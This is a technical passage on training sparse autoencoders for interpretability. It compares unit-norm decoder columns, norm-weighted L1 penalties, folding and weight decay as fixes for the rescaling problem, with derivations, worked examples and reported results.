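The post doesn't say how far the norms drifted, but a rough calculation suggests the drift could be large. Nanda trained on 2 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, which is about 490,000 steps, and each column had 2,048 entries. Suppose every step moved every entry by 0.0001 and was perpendicular to the column. The squared length would then grow by about 0.00002 per step and reach 11 by the end, which is a norm of 3.3. Noisy gradients would make the real steps smaller. Still, a latent with a decoder norm of 3.3 has an effective L1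 coefficient less than a third of the nominal one, and a latent whose column moved less is penalized more heavily.

Here the columns grow only because they move in finite steps. The L1 penalty no longer drives the growth, as it did in the previous section, because the projection has removed the gradient that lengthens the columns. As a result of the growth, the penalty again applies unequally across latents.

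Two of Nanda's results don't depend on the lengths of encoder rows or decoder columns, so the unequal penalty could have influenced them only indirectly, by changing what the SAE learned. The first is the median cosine similarity of 0.5 between encoder rows and decoder columns. The second is that about 92% of the latents outside a very rarely active group have columns spread over many neurons, which is based on shares of a column's squared weights. Comparisons of size need more care. In an analysis of the rarely active latents, Nanda notes that the meaningful quantity is the encoder norm times the decoder norm, not the encoder norm alone, and finds that the two have similar distributions.

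It is easy to leave out the reset by mistake. The Anthropic appendix says the team used the projection "instead" of its first approach, resetting the lengths, so a reader could conclude that the projection replaces the reset. Gao and colleagues explicitly list both. The AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, a decoder component from a software library for SAEs, also separates the two operations. The component adjusts the gradient automatically by default, but the user's training code has to call the reset after each gradient step, and omitting that call reproduces Nanda's bug.

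### Does the constraint help in other ways?

Gao and colleagues found that holding decoder columns at unit length slightly improves TopK SAEs. TopK has no L1 penalty, so the improvement can't come from restoring that penalty's effect. They show it for a single setting, GPT-2 small with about 128,000 latents, 32 of them active per input.

One possible explanation is that unit columns make all latents learn at similar speeds. Costa and Tolooshams derive that for a column of length ‖d‖, a gradient step changes the direction by η/‖d‖ times the perpendicular part of the gradient. Long columns therefore turn more slowly than short ones given the same gradient. They also tend to turn more slowly under Adam, because a step of fixed size turns a longer column through a smaller angle. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

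Holding decoder columns at unit length may no longer help when another part of the architecture controls the scale. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) studies SAEs that score latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the input. In one family of these SAEs, a final operation rescales the reconstruction to the length of the centered input, and the paper calls unit-norm constraints on the encoder and decoder "decorative" when this operation is used. The runs behind this finding used only 5 million tokens, and the architecture differs considerably from a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.

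Some evidence also comes from small image models. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained L1 SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits and compared runs with different random seeds. With free columns and separately initialized encoders and decoders, 3.6% of decoder columns matched a column in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. With unit columns and a decoder initialized as a copy of the encoder, 48.3% did. When the encoder rows also had to match, the figures were 0% and 1.7%. Because both the constraint and the initialization changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

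*Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (Jiang and de la Iglesia, 2021) found a large difference in a related model, a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution over latent values instead of a single set of values. Of the original model's 450 decoder columns for patches of natural images, 296 looked like noise and had lengths close to zero. In a version with unit columns, only 76 were in the corresponding inactive group, and the mean squared error dropped from 0.00875 to 0.00769. That version also had a more powerful encoder and a weaker sparsity term, so the constraint can't explain all of the improvement. Most of the original model's columns were also too short, whereas the problem in L1 SAEs is that columns are too long.

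### Normalizing inside the forward pass

A different way to obtain unit columns is to build the division into the decoder. The SAE stores an unconstrained vector v for each latent and computes the column from it on every forward pass:

d = v/‖v‖

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* takes this approach to prevent rescaling in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Its SAEs reconstruct attention queries, the vectors that a language model uses to select information from other tokens. They divide each decoder column v by the larger of ‖v‖ and γ, a small constant that prevents division by zero. As long as ‖v‖ is above γ, the resulting column has length 1 in every forward pass, so making v longer changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty.

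The gradient now has to pass through the division. If v changes by a small vector δ, the column changes by (δ − (δ·d)d)/‖v‖, because the part of δ along v affects only the length that the division removes. With g again denoting the gradient with respect to d, the gradient with respect to v is

∇_v L = (g − (g·d)d)/‖v‖

The numerator is the projected gradient, so normalizing inside the forward pass automatically removes the component parallel to v before the gradient reaches Adam. The column also doesn't need to be rescaled to unit length after each update, because the next forward pass divides v by its length.

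The remaining difference is the factor 1/‖v‖. If latent 2 stores v = (1.2, 1.6), its column is still (0.6, 0.8), but on the input (1, 2) the gradient with respect to v is (0.64, −0.48), half the projected gradient from before. The step is half as long and acts on a vector twice as long, so it turns the column about a quarter as far. With η = 0.1, a plain gradient step turns it by 2.3 degrees, compared with 9.1 degrees when v has length 1. Under Adam, the angle is roughly proportional to 1/‖v‖ instead of 1/‖v‖², because Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradient.

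v tends to grow because plain gradient steps on it are perpendicular to it, which is also why Nanda's columns grew. Here the growth can't weaken the L1 penalty, but it slows learning, especially for latents whose columns have moved a lot. Projection followed by a reset avoids this slowdown. Resetting v to length 1 after each step combines the methods without changing the SAE's output. The gradient with respect to v is then exactly the projected gradient, and the training step is identical to the four-step procedure above.

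If ‖v‖ falls below γ, the column becomes v/γ, whose length is less than 1. The gradient then keeps its component parallel to v, so the column's length can change until it reaches 1. This should rarely happen when γ is small, because the L1 penalty favors longer columns.

Jiang and de la Iglesia compare their method to weight normalization, which writes a weight vector as (s/‖v‖)v and trains the length s separately from the direction. Their training instead resets the columns to unit length after each update, but they note that this constraint corresponds to weight normalization with s = 1. In an L1 SAE, s must be fixed because training it would fully restore the rescaling problem.

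### The constraint in current SAEs

Unit-length columns were still common in 2026. Jedryszek and Crook describe them as a frequent choice in recent work and as part of SAEBench's default SAE implementations. They use unit-length columns in all their experiments on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, including those with TopK SAEs.

Implementations differ in how much of the procedure they include. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (*PHYSSAE*, 2026) use ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to study neural networks that solve physics equations. They reset the columns to unit length after every Adam step because otherwise "the scale could move freely between encoder, decoder and codes". They mention no projection. By the argument above, resetting alone still fixes the scale but somewhat distorts Adam's steps.

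*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses both operations on several SAE types, including ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The columns are normalized when the gradient is projected, before the optimizer step rather than after it. If the code follows that order, each step leaves the columns slightly off length 1 until the next normalization, but the deviation can't accumulate. After training, the columns are normalized once more, and the encoder is adjusted to keep the SAE's output the same.

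The practical drawback of the constraint is that it requires what Brzozowski and Chung call "careful synchronization with the Adam optimizer". They avoid this by leaving the column norms free and weighting each activation in the penalty by the norm of its decoder column.

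## Weighting each L1 term by the decoder norm

Anthropic introduced the norm-weighted L1 penalty in April 2024, in a note by Tom Conerly and four colleagues within Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research reports. The new loss multiplies each activation by its latent's decoder norm. Training minimizes the average over the dataset of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f‖d‖

where the sum runs over the latents. The decoder columns can have any length. The penalty is now λ times the sum of the scaled activations, and each scaled activation is the length of the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction.

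### Why a longer column no longer helps

Rescaling a latent by c changes its activation to f/c and its decoder norm to c‖d‖. The product stays the same:

(f/c)(c‖d‖) = f‖d‖

Rescaling doesn't change the reconstruction either, so the whole loss stays the same on every input. In the earlier example with two latents, rescaling both by 10 cut the plain penalty from 0.25 to 0.025, but the norm-weighted penalty stays at 0.25. Latent 2, for instance, now has an activation of 0.15 and a decoder column of length 10, and their product is still 1.5. The JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues calls this penalty "reparameterisation-invariant L1" and notes that it makes a constraint on the decoder norms unnecessary.

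The new penalty also can't fall below λ‖x̂ − b_d‖, because the lengths of several vectors add up to at least the length of their sum. It reaches this minimum when all the active columns point the same way. If the reconstruction is made up of k perpendicular vectors of equal length, the penalty is √k times the minimum, which is about 7 times for 50 active latents and about 28 times for 768. Using fewer latents therefore lowers the loss again, which wasn't reliably true when training could lengthen the columns without increasing the penalty.

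The plain and norm-weighted penalties are equal for an SAE whose decoder columns all have length 1. Any SAE with unconstrained columns can be rescaled to unit columns without changing the norm-weighted loss. So for a given λ, the lowest reachable loss is the same with the unit-norm constraint as with the norm-weighted penalty. If the two methods produce different SAEs, the cause must be the path training takes or which of several good solutions it reaches. Gao and colleagues accordingly say that an L1 SAE needs either the constraint or the norm-weighted penalty.

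The SAE that rebuilds the number 1 with a single latent shows the same thing in numbers. With a column of length D, its loss is now

(1 − fD)² + λfD = (1 − s)² + λs

where s = fD is the scaled activation. D has dropped out. The best s is 1 − λ/2 for every D, and for λ = 1 the results are as follows.

| Length D | Best activation f | Reconstruction fD | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
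| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Under the plain penalty, the loss ranged from 1 at D = 0.5, where the latent stayed off, to about 0.01 at D = 100. The weighted penalty still causes shrinkage, because the reconstruction is 0.5 instead of 1 at every D. Anthropic lists shrinkage among the problems that still need work.

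### The two gradients

The penalty now depends on the activation and on the column, so it contributes to both gradients. On one input with reconstruction error r = x − x̂, the slope of the loss with respect to f is

−2r·d + λ‖d‖

and the gradient with respect to d is

−2fr + λf d/‖d‖

The first term in each expression comes from the squared error and is the same as before. The plain penalty pushes every active latent down with strength λ, while the new one does so with strength λ‖d‖. The new penalty also acts directly on the decoder column, which the plain one does not, shortening it along its own direction with strength λf, whatever its current length.

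Let e = r·d/‖d‖ be the component of the error along the column. With the weighted penalty, the slope of the loss with respect to f is −‖d‖(2e − λ), and the slope with respect to the column's length is −f(2e − λ). Both are zero at e = λ/2, so once the activation reaches its best value on an input, that input contributes no gradient to the column's length. Under the plain penalty, the activation settled at e = λ/(2‖d‖), where lengthening the column would still reduce the squared error.

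A column can still grow when the reconstruction is too short. On the input (2.2, 1.6), latent 2 of the worked example has activation 1.5, a column of length 1 and e = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to the column's length is −1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = −1.35, so a descent step lengthens the column. But with the weighting, a longer column raises the penalty just as a larger activation would. In a full SAE the encoder can't set f separately for every input, so the balance holds only on average, meaning that the mean of f(2e − λ) is zero for each latent at a solution.

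The extra term also removes the difficulty with Adam. Under the unit-norm constraint, the raw decoder gradient at a solution was −λF d, where F is the latent's mean activation. For a unit column, the new penalty adds +λF d, so the full gradient is zero at the solution and training needs neither a projection nor a reset. This is why Brzozowski and Chung write that the penalty "requires no constrained optimizer".

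### What gradient flow conserves

Under the plain penalty, the growth law followed from the fact that increasing c lowered the loss. Now the loss doesn't depend on c, so the chain rule gives

d·∇_d L − w·∇_w L − b∇_b L = 0

and under gradient flow

rate of change of (‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b²) = 0

The right side was 2λF under the unweighted penalty and is now zero. The weighted penalty reduces ‖d‖² at the rate 2λF‖d‖ through its gradient with respect to the decoder column, and reduces ‖w‖² + b² at the same rate through its gradient with respect to the activations, so the difference between the two stays constant.

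Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved a general law of this kind. Under gradient flow, the difference between the squared norms of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant. Their theorem assumes that the loss depends only on the network's output, but the norm-weighted penalty also depends on hidden activations and decoder norms. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) fits this case better because it derives conserved quantities from symmetries of the loss itself and includes the bias when it analyzes ReLU neurons.

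The conserved difference keeps the column from growing without limit. If an encoder row starts as a copy of its column and the bias starts at zero, the difference stays at zero. In the one-latent example with input 1, no bias and λ = 1, this means w = D throughout training. Training ends at D² = 0.5, or D ≈ 0.71, whereas under the plain penalty D kept growing as the cube root of time. If training starts from D = 1 and w = 0.1 instead, gradient flow ends at D ≈ 1.09 and w ≈ 0.46. The product wD is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.75, so the two final SAEs differ only in how they divide the scale between encoder and decoder.

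The finite steps of real training disturb the balance. For gradient descent with learning rate η, Kunin and colleagues find that the difference drifts at a rate given by subtracting the squared length of the encoder gradients from that of the decoder gradient, then multiplying by η. Their predictions closely matched measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier. Adam follows a different rule, so columns can drift with Adam too. This drift can go in either direction and doesn't weaken the L1 penalty as the drift in Nanda's replication did.

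The starting lengths of the encoder rows and decoder columns can still affect what an SAE learns, because they change how fast the weights turn. Dividing a latent's encoder row by c and multiplying its decoder column by c also multiplies the encoder gradient by c. A plain gradient step then turns the shorter row about c² times as far, and the longer column only about 1/c² times as far. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows the effect of such differences in small networks without a sparsity penalty, where eight neurons started out computing the same function. When all eight had the same balance of input and output weights, they shared the target feature equally. When one had a larger output weight relative to its input weights and the other seven had the opposite imbalance, that neuron learned the feature alone and the others' contributions vanished.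 This result doesn't predict what happens in SAEs, where latents start in different directions, but it shows that rescaling weights can change what a network learns even when it leaves the loss unchanged.

### Folding

With free columns, f on its own says little about how strongly a latent contributes. Anthropic therefore converts each trained SAE into an equivalent one with unit columns before analyzing it. This conversion, called folding here, is a rescaling by c = 1/‖d‖:

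1. Compute the length ‖d‖ of each decoder column and store it.
2. Multiply the latent's encoder row w and bias b by ‖d‖.
3. Divide the column d by ‖d‖.
4. Leave the decoder bias b_d as it is.

The new activation is f‖d‖, the old activation f multiplied by the norm of its decoder column. Suppose training had produced the two-latent example at different scales, with decoder columns of length 0.5 for latent 1 and 4 for latent 2. The table shows the SAE before and after folding, with activations on the input (2.2, 1.6).

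| | Row w | Bias b | Activation f | Column d | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 before | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2.0 | (0.5, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
| Latent 1 after | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1.0 | (1, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
| Latent 2 before | (0, 0.3125) | −0.125 | 0.375 | (2.4, 3.2) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| Latent 2 after | (0, 1.25) | −0.5 | 1.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.2) |

The reconstruction is (1.9, 1.2) both times. On the input (1, 2), latent 1 is off in both versions. Latent 2 has activation 0.5 before folding and 2 after, and adds (1.2, 1.6) either way.

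Before folding, latent 1 appears more than five times as active as latent 2, although it adds a shorter vector. Folding reverses the order.

The lengths in step 1 have to come from the original columns. If a program normalizes the decoder before measuring it, every length is 1 and the encoder doesn't change. The example's reconstruction would then be 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0.375 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.225, 0.3) instead of (2.2, 1.6).

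*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applies the same convention to SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and uses "feature activation" to mean the product f‖d‖.

### What else changed in April 2024

Anthropic changed much more than the penalty. The table compares the new recipe with the one that Bricken and colleagues used in October 2023.

| | October 2023 | April 2024 |
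|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | Length 1 throughout | Free, starting at a length of 0.05 to 1 |
| Encoder at the start | Random (Kaiming uniform) | Transpose of the decoder |
| Decoder bias at the start | Geometric median of the data | 0 |
| Encoder input | x − b_d | x |
| Learning rate | Annealing gave no benefit | Falls linearly to 0 over the last 20% of steps |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
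| Steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default |
| Dead latents | Resampling at four points | No resampling |

In the new recipe, λ rises linearly from 0 to a default final value of 5 over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 of 200,000 steps. The optimizer is Adam without weight decay. Gradient clipping scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm exceeds 1.

The recipe also multiplies the dataset by a constant so that the average input has length √n, which makes a given λ comparable across language models of different sizes. This is needed because the norm-weighted penalty removes only the effect of rescaling between the SAE's encoder and decoder. If every input and its reconstruction became ten times longer, the squared error would grow 100-fold but the penalty only tenfold, so λ would have to grow tenfold to keep the same trade-off.

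The range of starting lengths looks arbitrary, and Anthropic admits to having set it "in an unprincipled way" based on n and m. A short calculation suggests why the choice should depend on both. Suppose the columns point in random directions and have length ℓ, and the encoder is the decoder's transpose. About half the latents are then on for any input x, and each of these returns ℓ²/n of x on average. The untrained SAE's average output is therefore

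(mℓ²/2n) x

With n = 512, m = 131,072 and ℓ = 0.1, this is 1.28x, a reasonable starting point. With ℓ = 1 it would be 128x. Raising m with ℓ fixed makes the output overshoot more, which fits Anthropic's observation that the initial reconstruction loss increases with m. The team thinks a better initialization might make gradient clipping unnecessary.

### The April 2024 results

Anthropic reports nine runs on small language models with one or four layers. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096. The values in the table are rounded, and those in the L1 column depend on how Anthropic scales the activations.

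| Site | λ | L0 | L1 | Normalized squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
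| | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

In these runs, raising λ from 2 to 10 cuts L0, as intended, by a factor of five in the one-layer model and by a factor of nine or ten at the other two sites, and it worsens reconstruction at all three. But no run uses the new recipe with unit-length columns, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the norm-weighted penalty. The 2023 SAE of the same size, which recovered 94.5%, isn't a controlled comparison either, because its recipe differs in many other ways and its L0 may not match.

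The team describes the change to free columns and the weighted penalty this way: "We believe this was the most important change we made". The same note says "We haven't ablated every decision", so this is an informed judgment from people who ran many experiments, and others need to test it. It is also a judgment about the training loss, which the team was trying to lower. The team says it didn't grapple with the fact that this loss isn't the ultimate objective. It usually required a change to reduce the loss consistently by at least 1%, or to simplify the setup while keeping the loss roughly the same.

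According to the note, L0 can be unstable, which makes the natural alternative of comparing runs at equal L0 less reliable. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

Anthropic dropped resampling because under 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. A latent counted as dead if it didn't activate on 10 million samples. In the 2023 setup, large SAEs often had many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. The JumpReLU paper adds some outside support, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues no longer needed resampling to avoid dead latents after they switched their Gated SAEs to the norm-weighted penalty.

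The share of dead latents did not stay low at larger scale. One month later, Templeton and colleagues used the same loss with λ = 5 on Claude 3 Sonnet and found about 2% dead latents in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million, by the same 10-million-token standard. The much smaller SAEs of Brzozowski and Chung also had many dead latents under this penalty, so the share evidently depends on other parts of the setup too.

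### The January 2025 penalty

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later recipe that keeps the decoder norm but no longer uses an L1 penalty. The encoder is a JumpReLU with a learned threshold θ for each latent, and the sparsity penalty is

λ_S Σ tanh(4f‖d‖)

The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. A scaled activation of 0.1 contributes tanh(0.4) = 0.38 to the sum, one of 0.5 contributes 0.96, and one of 1 contributes 0.999. The sum is therefore close to a count of the active latents, except that weakly active ones add much less than 1. Making a strongly active latent smaller hardly reduces the penalty, so there is much less shrinkage than with L1.

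The norm has to be inside the tanh, because rescaling could otherwise shrink this penalty just as it shrinks the plain L1 penalty.

A second term keeps latents from dying. Anthropic calls it the pre-act loss and writes it as

λ_P Σ ReLU(θ − f)‖d‖

This term applies a small penalty to latents that are off, with λ_P = 0.000003, and the team found it extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. The decoder norm multiplies the difference between a threshold θ and an activation. If rescaling divides θ by c along with w and b, the difference shrinks by a factor of c and the norm grows by the same factor, so this term doesn't change either.

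The whole loss is thus scale invariant, but the training gradients aren't. A threshold function has no derivative at its jump, so the recipe estimates one from the pre-activations that fall within a fixed-width window around θ. Rescaling a latent by c > 1 moves its pre-activations closer together, so more of them fall in the window. Two SAEs with identical outputs and losses can therefore receive different threshold updates, even after accounting for the rescaling.

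The coefficient λ_S also now rises throughout training instead of only during the first 5%. When the SAE reconstructs its own input, the encoder now starts as the decoder's transpose times n/m, a factor that cancels the growth with m in the calculation above. The recipe still uses no weight decay. As in 2024, Anthropic cautions that it hasn't extensively ablated these decisions.

The update repeats the four folding formulas from 2024 but gives no rule for the thresholds. To preserve the symmetry, folding must also multiply θ by ‖d‖, as it does the encoder row and bias. Suppose latent 2 from the folding example, whose decoder column has length 4, had a threshold of 0.3. On an input whose second entry is 1, its pre-activation is 0.3125 − 0.125 = 0.1875, so it stays off. After folding, the pre-activation is 0.75. The correct threshold, 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, keeps the latent off, but the old threshold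 of 0.3 would switch it on and change the reconstruction.

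## Limiting decoder norms with weight decay or an upper bound

A third way to stop rescaling is to leave the columns free and the L1 penalty unweighted, but to add a term that grows with the length of each column. Training then minimizes the average over the dataset of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f + μ Σ ‖d‖²

where μ sets the strength of the new term. Adding squared weights to a loss is known as weight decay, and it is older than its use against rescaling. Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of lecture notes, applies it to both layers of a sigmoid autoencoder to help prevent overfitting. For sparse coding, Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, list weight decay and columns of constant length as the usual ways to keep an L1 penalty from collapsing.

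Lu and colleagues explain in an appendix that shrinking the activations still lowers the sparsity penalty, but the decoder weights must grow to compensate, and weight decay penalizes that growth. Scaling the decoder weights by c multiplies the decay term by c², so at some point further rescaling raises the loss. They don't calculate that point in the appendix, but the calculation is short for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.

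### The best scale for a latent

Let A be a latent's mean activation over the training data and D its decoder norm. Rescaling by c changes its two penalty terms to

λA/c + μc²D²

The first term falls as c grows and the second rises. The slope is zero when c³ = λA/(2μD²), and putting this c back into the sum gives

3 · 2^(−2/3) · μ^(1/3) · λ^(2/3) · (AD)^(2/3)

For example, if λ = 0.1, μ = 0.01, A = 1.6 and D = 1, then c³ = 0.16/0.02 = 8, so the best c is 2.

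| c | Mean activation | Decoder norm | L1 term | Decay term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 10 | 0.016 | 1 | 1.016 |

The formula gives 1.890 × 0.2154 × 0.2154 × 1.368 = 0.12, which matches the table. For a latent that starts with A = 0.16 and D = 10, the best c is 0.2, which gives the same activation of 0.8 and norm of 2. The result depends only on the product AD, the latent's mean scaled activation, so weight decay fixes the scale.

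The chain-rule identity from the earlier growth law leads to the same place. With weight decay, the law becomes

rate of change of (‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b²) = 2λF − 4μ‖d‖²

where F is again the mean activation. At a solution the right side is zero, so 2μ‖d‖² = λF for every latent. One could check this on a trained SAE: if the ratio of ‖d‖² to F differs between live latents, training stopped before the scales had settled.

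Lu and colleagues list sensitivity to λ and μ as a drawback of SAEs trained this way. For L1 SAEs, they used λ = 0.32 and μ = 0.2 on activations from a Pythia language model, but λ = 0.003 and μ = 0.01 on text embeddings. When a ReLU SAE is at its best scale, however, the combined penalty depends on the two coefficients only through λ²μ. Doubling λ and dividing μ by four therefore leaves the best reconstructions the same and doubles the decoder norms. This means that a search over both coefficients explores a single trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

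### Heavier pressure on rare latents

At the best scale, a latent's decoder norm is proportional to the cube root of its mean scaled activation. The combined L1 and weight decay penalty then grows with the two-thirds power of that mean, not linearly as an L1 penalty would, so a latent with a small mean incurs more penalty per unit of scaled activation than a latent with a large one. If one latent's mean is a thousand times smaller than another's, its decoder norm is a tenth as large and its effective L1 coefficient λ/‖d‖ is ten times as high.

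The mean includes inputs on which the latent is off, so the extra pressure applies to latents that fire rarely, even if they fire strongly. For example, suppose one latent has to reconstruct the number 1, as before, but the input is 1 on only a fraction p of the data and 0 on the rest. With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the best solutions are as follows.

| Share p | Decoder norm with weight decay | Reconstruction with weight decay | Reconstruction with norm-weighted L1 |
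|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.970 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.665 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

In this example, the latent is worth keeping only if p is above 4μλ², which is 0.0004. Under the norm-weighted penalty, p makes no difference, because the benefit and the penalty both scale with it. Weight decay also discourages an SAE from splitting a latent. If two latents each take over half of the inputs on which one latent used to fire, and fire at the same strength, their combined penalty is 26% higher than the original latent's. The norm-weighted penalty would stay the same.

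These are derivations, not experimental results, and they assume that training reaches the best scale. If they hold in practice, they are a reason to avoid this fix for language models, where many interesting concepts, such as Arabic script, are rare.

Weight decay produces its weighting implicitly, while *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds a similar one into the loss. It multiplies each latent's L1 term by a weight that rises as the latent's running mean activation falls. The paper warns that a useful latent with a bad start can get such a high weight that it is permanently suppressed before the encoder has learned to use it. To reduce this risk, the method phases the weights in gradually after a delay, a schedule that weight decay lacks.

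### An upper bound on the length

Sparse coding more often uses a hard limit, such as the rule ‖d‖ ≤ 1 in the work of Mairal and colleagues. With a plain L1 penalty, this has nearly the same effect as requiring ‖d‖ = 1. Suppose a latent fires on some inputs and its decoder column has length 0.5. Doubling the column and halving the latent's activations stays within the limit, leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the latent's penalty, so the shorter column can't be optimal. At any minimum, every latent that fires therefore has a column of length 1, though unused latents can have shorter ones. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) uses this fact to replace the inequality with an equality.

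The inequality is convenient for computation because vectors of length at most 1, unlike those of length exactly 1, form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. With the activations held fixed, finding the best dictionary is then a convex problem. Mairal and colleagues solve it one column at a time and divide the updated column by its length only if that length exceeds 1. *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (Lee, Battle and colleagues, 2006) solves for all columns together. The solution has the form of a least-squares fit with weight decay, except that each column has its own decay coefficient, which the algorithm adjusts until the column satisfies the bound. On natural images, learning took a total of 260 seconds with this method, compared with 1,094 seconds with gradient descent and projection.

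Giving each decoder column its own decay coefficient keeps weight decay from shrinking the columns of rare latents too much. The balance 2μ‖d‖² = λF means that a column of length 1 needs μ = λF/2, so a latent that fires a tenth as often at the same strength gets a tenth of the decay. Ordinary weight decay applies the same μ to all columns. So does a bound on the sum of all squared lengths, one of the two constraints in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015), because a single multiplier enforces it. Frequently used latents then end up with longer columns than rare ones.

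During gradient descent, capping column lengths at 1 can still give different results from fixing them at 1. A short column has a high effective L1 coefficient, so its latent may switch off before the column grows to length 1. Resetting the column to exactly 1 at every step removes this risk. Jiang and de la Iglesia write the constraint as an upper bound but reset to exactly 1 in their code.

These rules are hard to apply to a decoder with several layers, because it has no single column per latent. For such decoders, Evtimova and LeCun constrain the activations instead. Their loss includes a term that is positive whenever the standard deviation of a latent's activations over a batch falls below a threshold, so shrinking the activations eventually raises the loss. With linear decoders, they found features and reconstructions comparable to those from fixed-length columns. An iterative optimizer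 computes their activations, and the encoder is trained to match them, so the result may not apply directly to a standard SAE.

### Adding weight decay to the two main fixes

Weight decay has a different role once another rule has dealt with the scale. Under the unit-norm constraint, each ‖d‖² is 1 and the decoder's decay term is a constant. Decay on the encoder still acts, but it can't shift scale to the decoder, so it makes the reconstructions themselves smaller. In the example with an input of 1 on a share p of the data, adding μw² to the loss changes the best activation from 1 − λ/2 to

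p(1 − λ/2)/(p + μ)

With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, this is 0.94 for p = 1 and 0.09 for p = 0.001. Rare latents are again worse off, here because the decay on a row does not depend on how often the latent fires. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* uses unit columns and applies decay only to the encoder bias, which affects how easily a latent switches on.

Under the norm-weighted L1 penalty, every rescaling of a latent gives the same loss, and weight decay on both the encoder and decoder selects one of them. Rescaling by c changes the decay term to μ(‖w‖²/c² + c²‖d‖²), which is lowest when the encoder row and decoder column have equal length. Latent 2 of the worked example has a row of length 1.25 and a column of length 1, so the decay term is lowest at c = √1.25, where both lengths are 1.118. If the bias decays too, ‖w‖² + b² replaces ‖w‖². Under gradient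 flow with decay on w, b and d, the difference ‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b², which is constant without decay, shrinks toward zero at rate 4μ.

Each latent still incurs a decay penalty of 2μ‖w‖‖d‖ at the balanced point, but with a small μ this hardly changes the objective. Decay on the decoder alone would be a mistake here because it would favor ever shorter decoder columns and ever larger encoder rows, the reverse of the original runaway, although the sparsity penalty would stay intact.

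### Weight regularization in the 2026 study

Jedryszek and Crook tested weight penalties on SAEs, mainly to see whether different random seeds would produce more similar latents. They added either the absolute values (L1) or the squares (L2) of all encoder and decoder weights to the loss.

The digit experiments used the L1 SAEs described earlier, with three seeds per setting. A latent counts as shared if both its encoder row and its decoder column match those of a latent from another seed. It counts as live if its encoder row and decoder column have a cosine similarity above 0.1, and the percentages below cover only live latents.

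| Weight penalty | Shared, free columns and separate initialization | Shared, unit columns and copied initialization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.7% |
| L1, coefficient 0.001 | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| L2, coefficient 0.00001 | 2.9% | 22.5% |

The L2 run with free columns matches the setup described at the start of this section, weight decay alongside a plain L1 penalty. Its seeds shared few latents, but the comparison didn't measure L0 or decoder norms, so it doesn't show how well the decay controlled the scale. The large gain in shared latents came with unit-norm columns, where only the encoder part of the L2 penalty has an effect, but L2 also lowered the average of each latent's best decoder match there, from 0.48 to 0.39.

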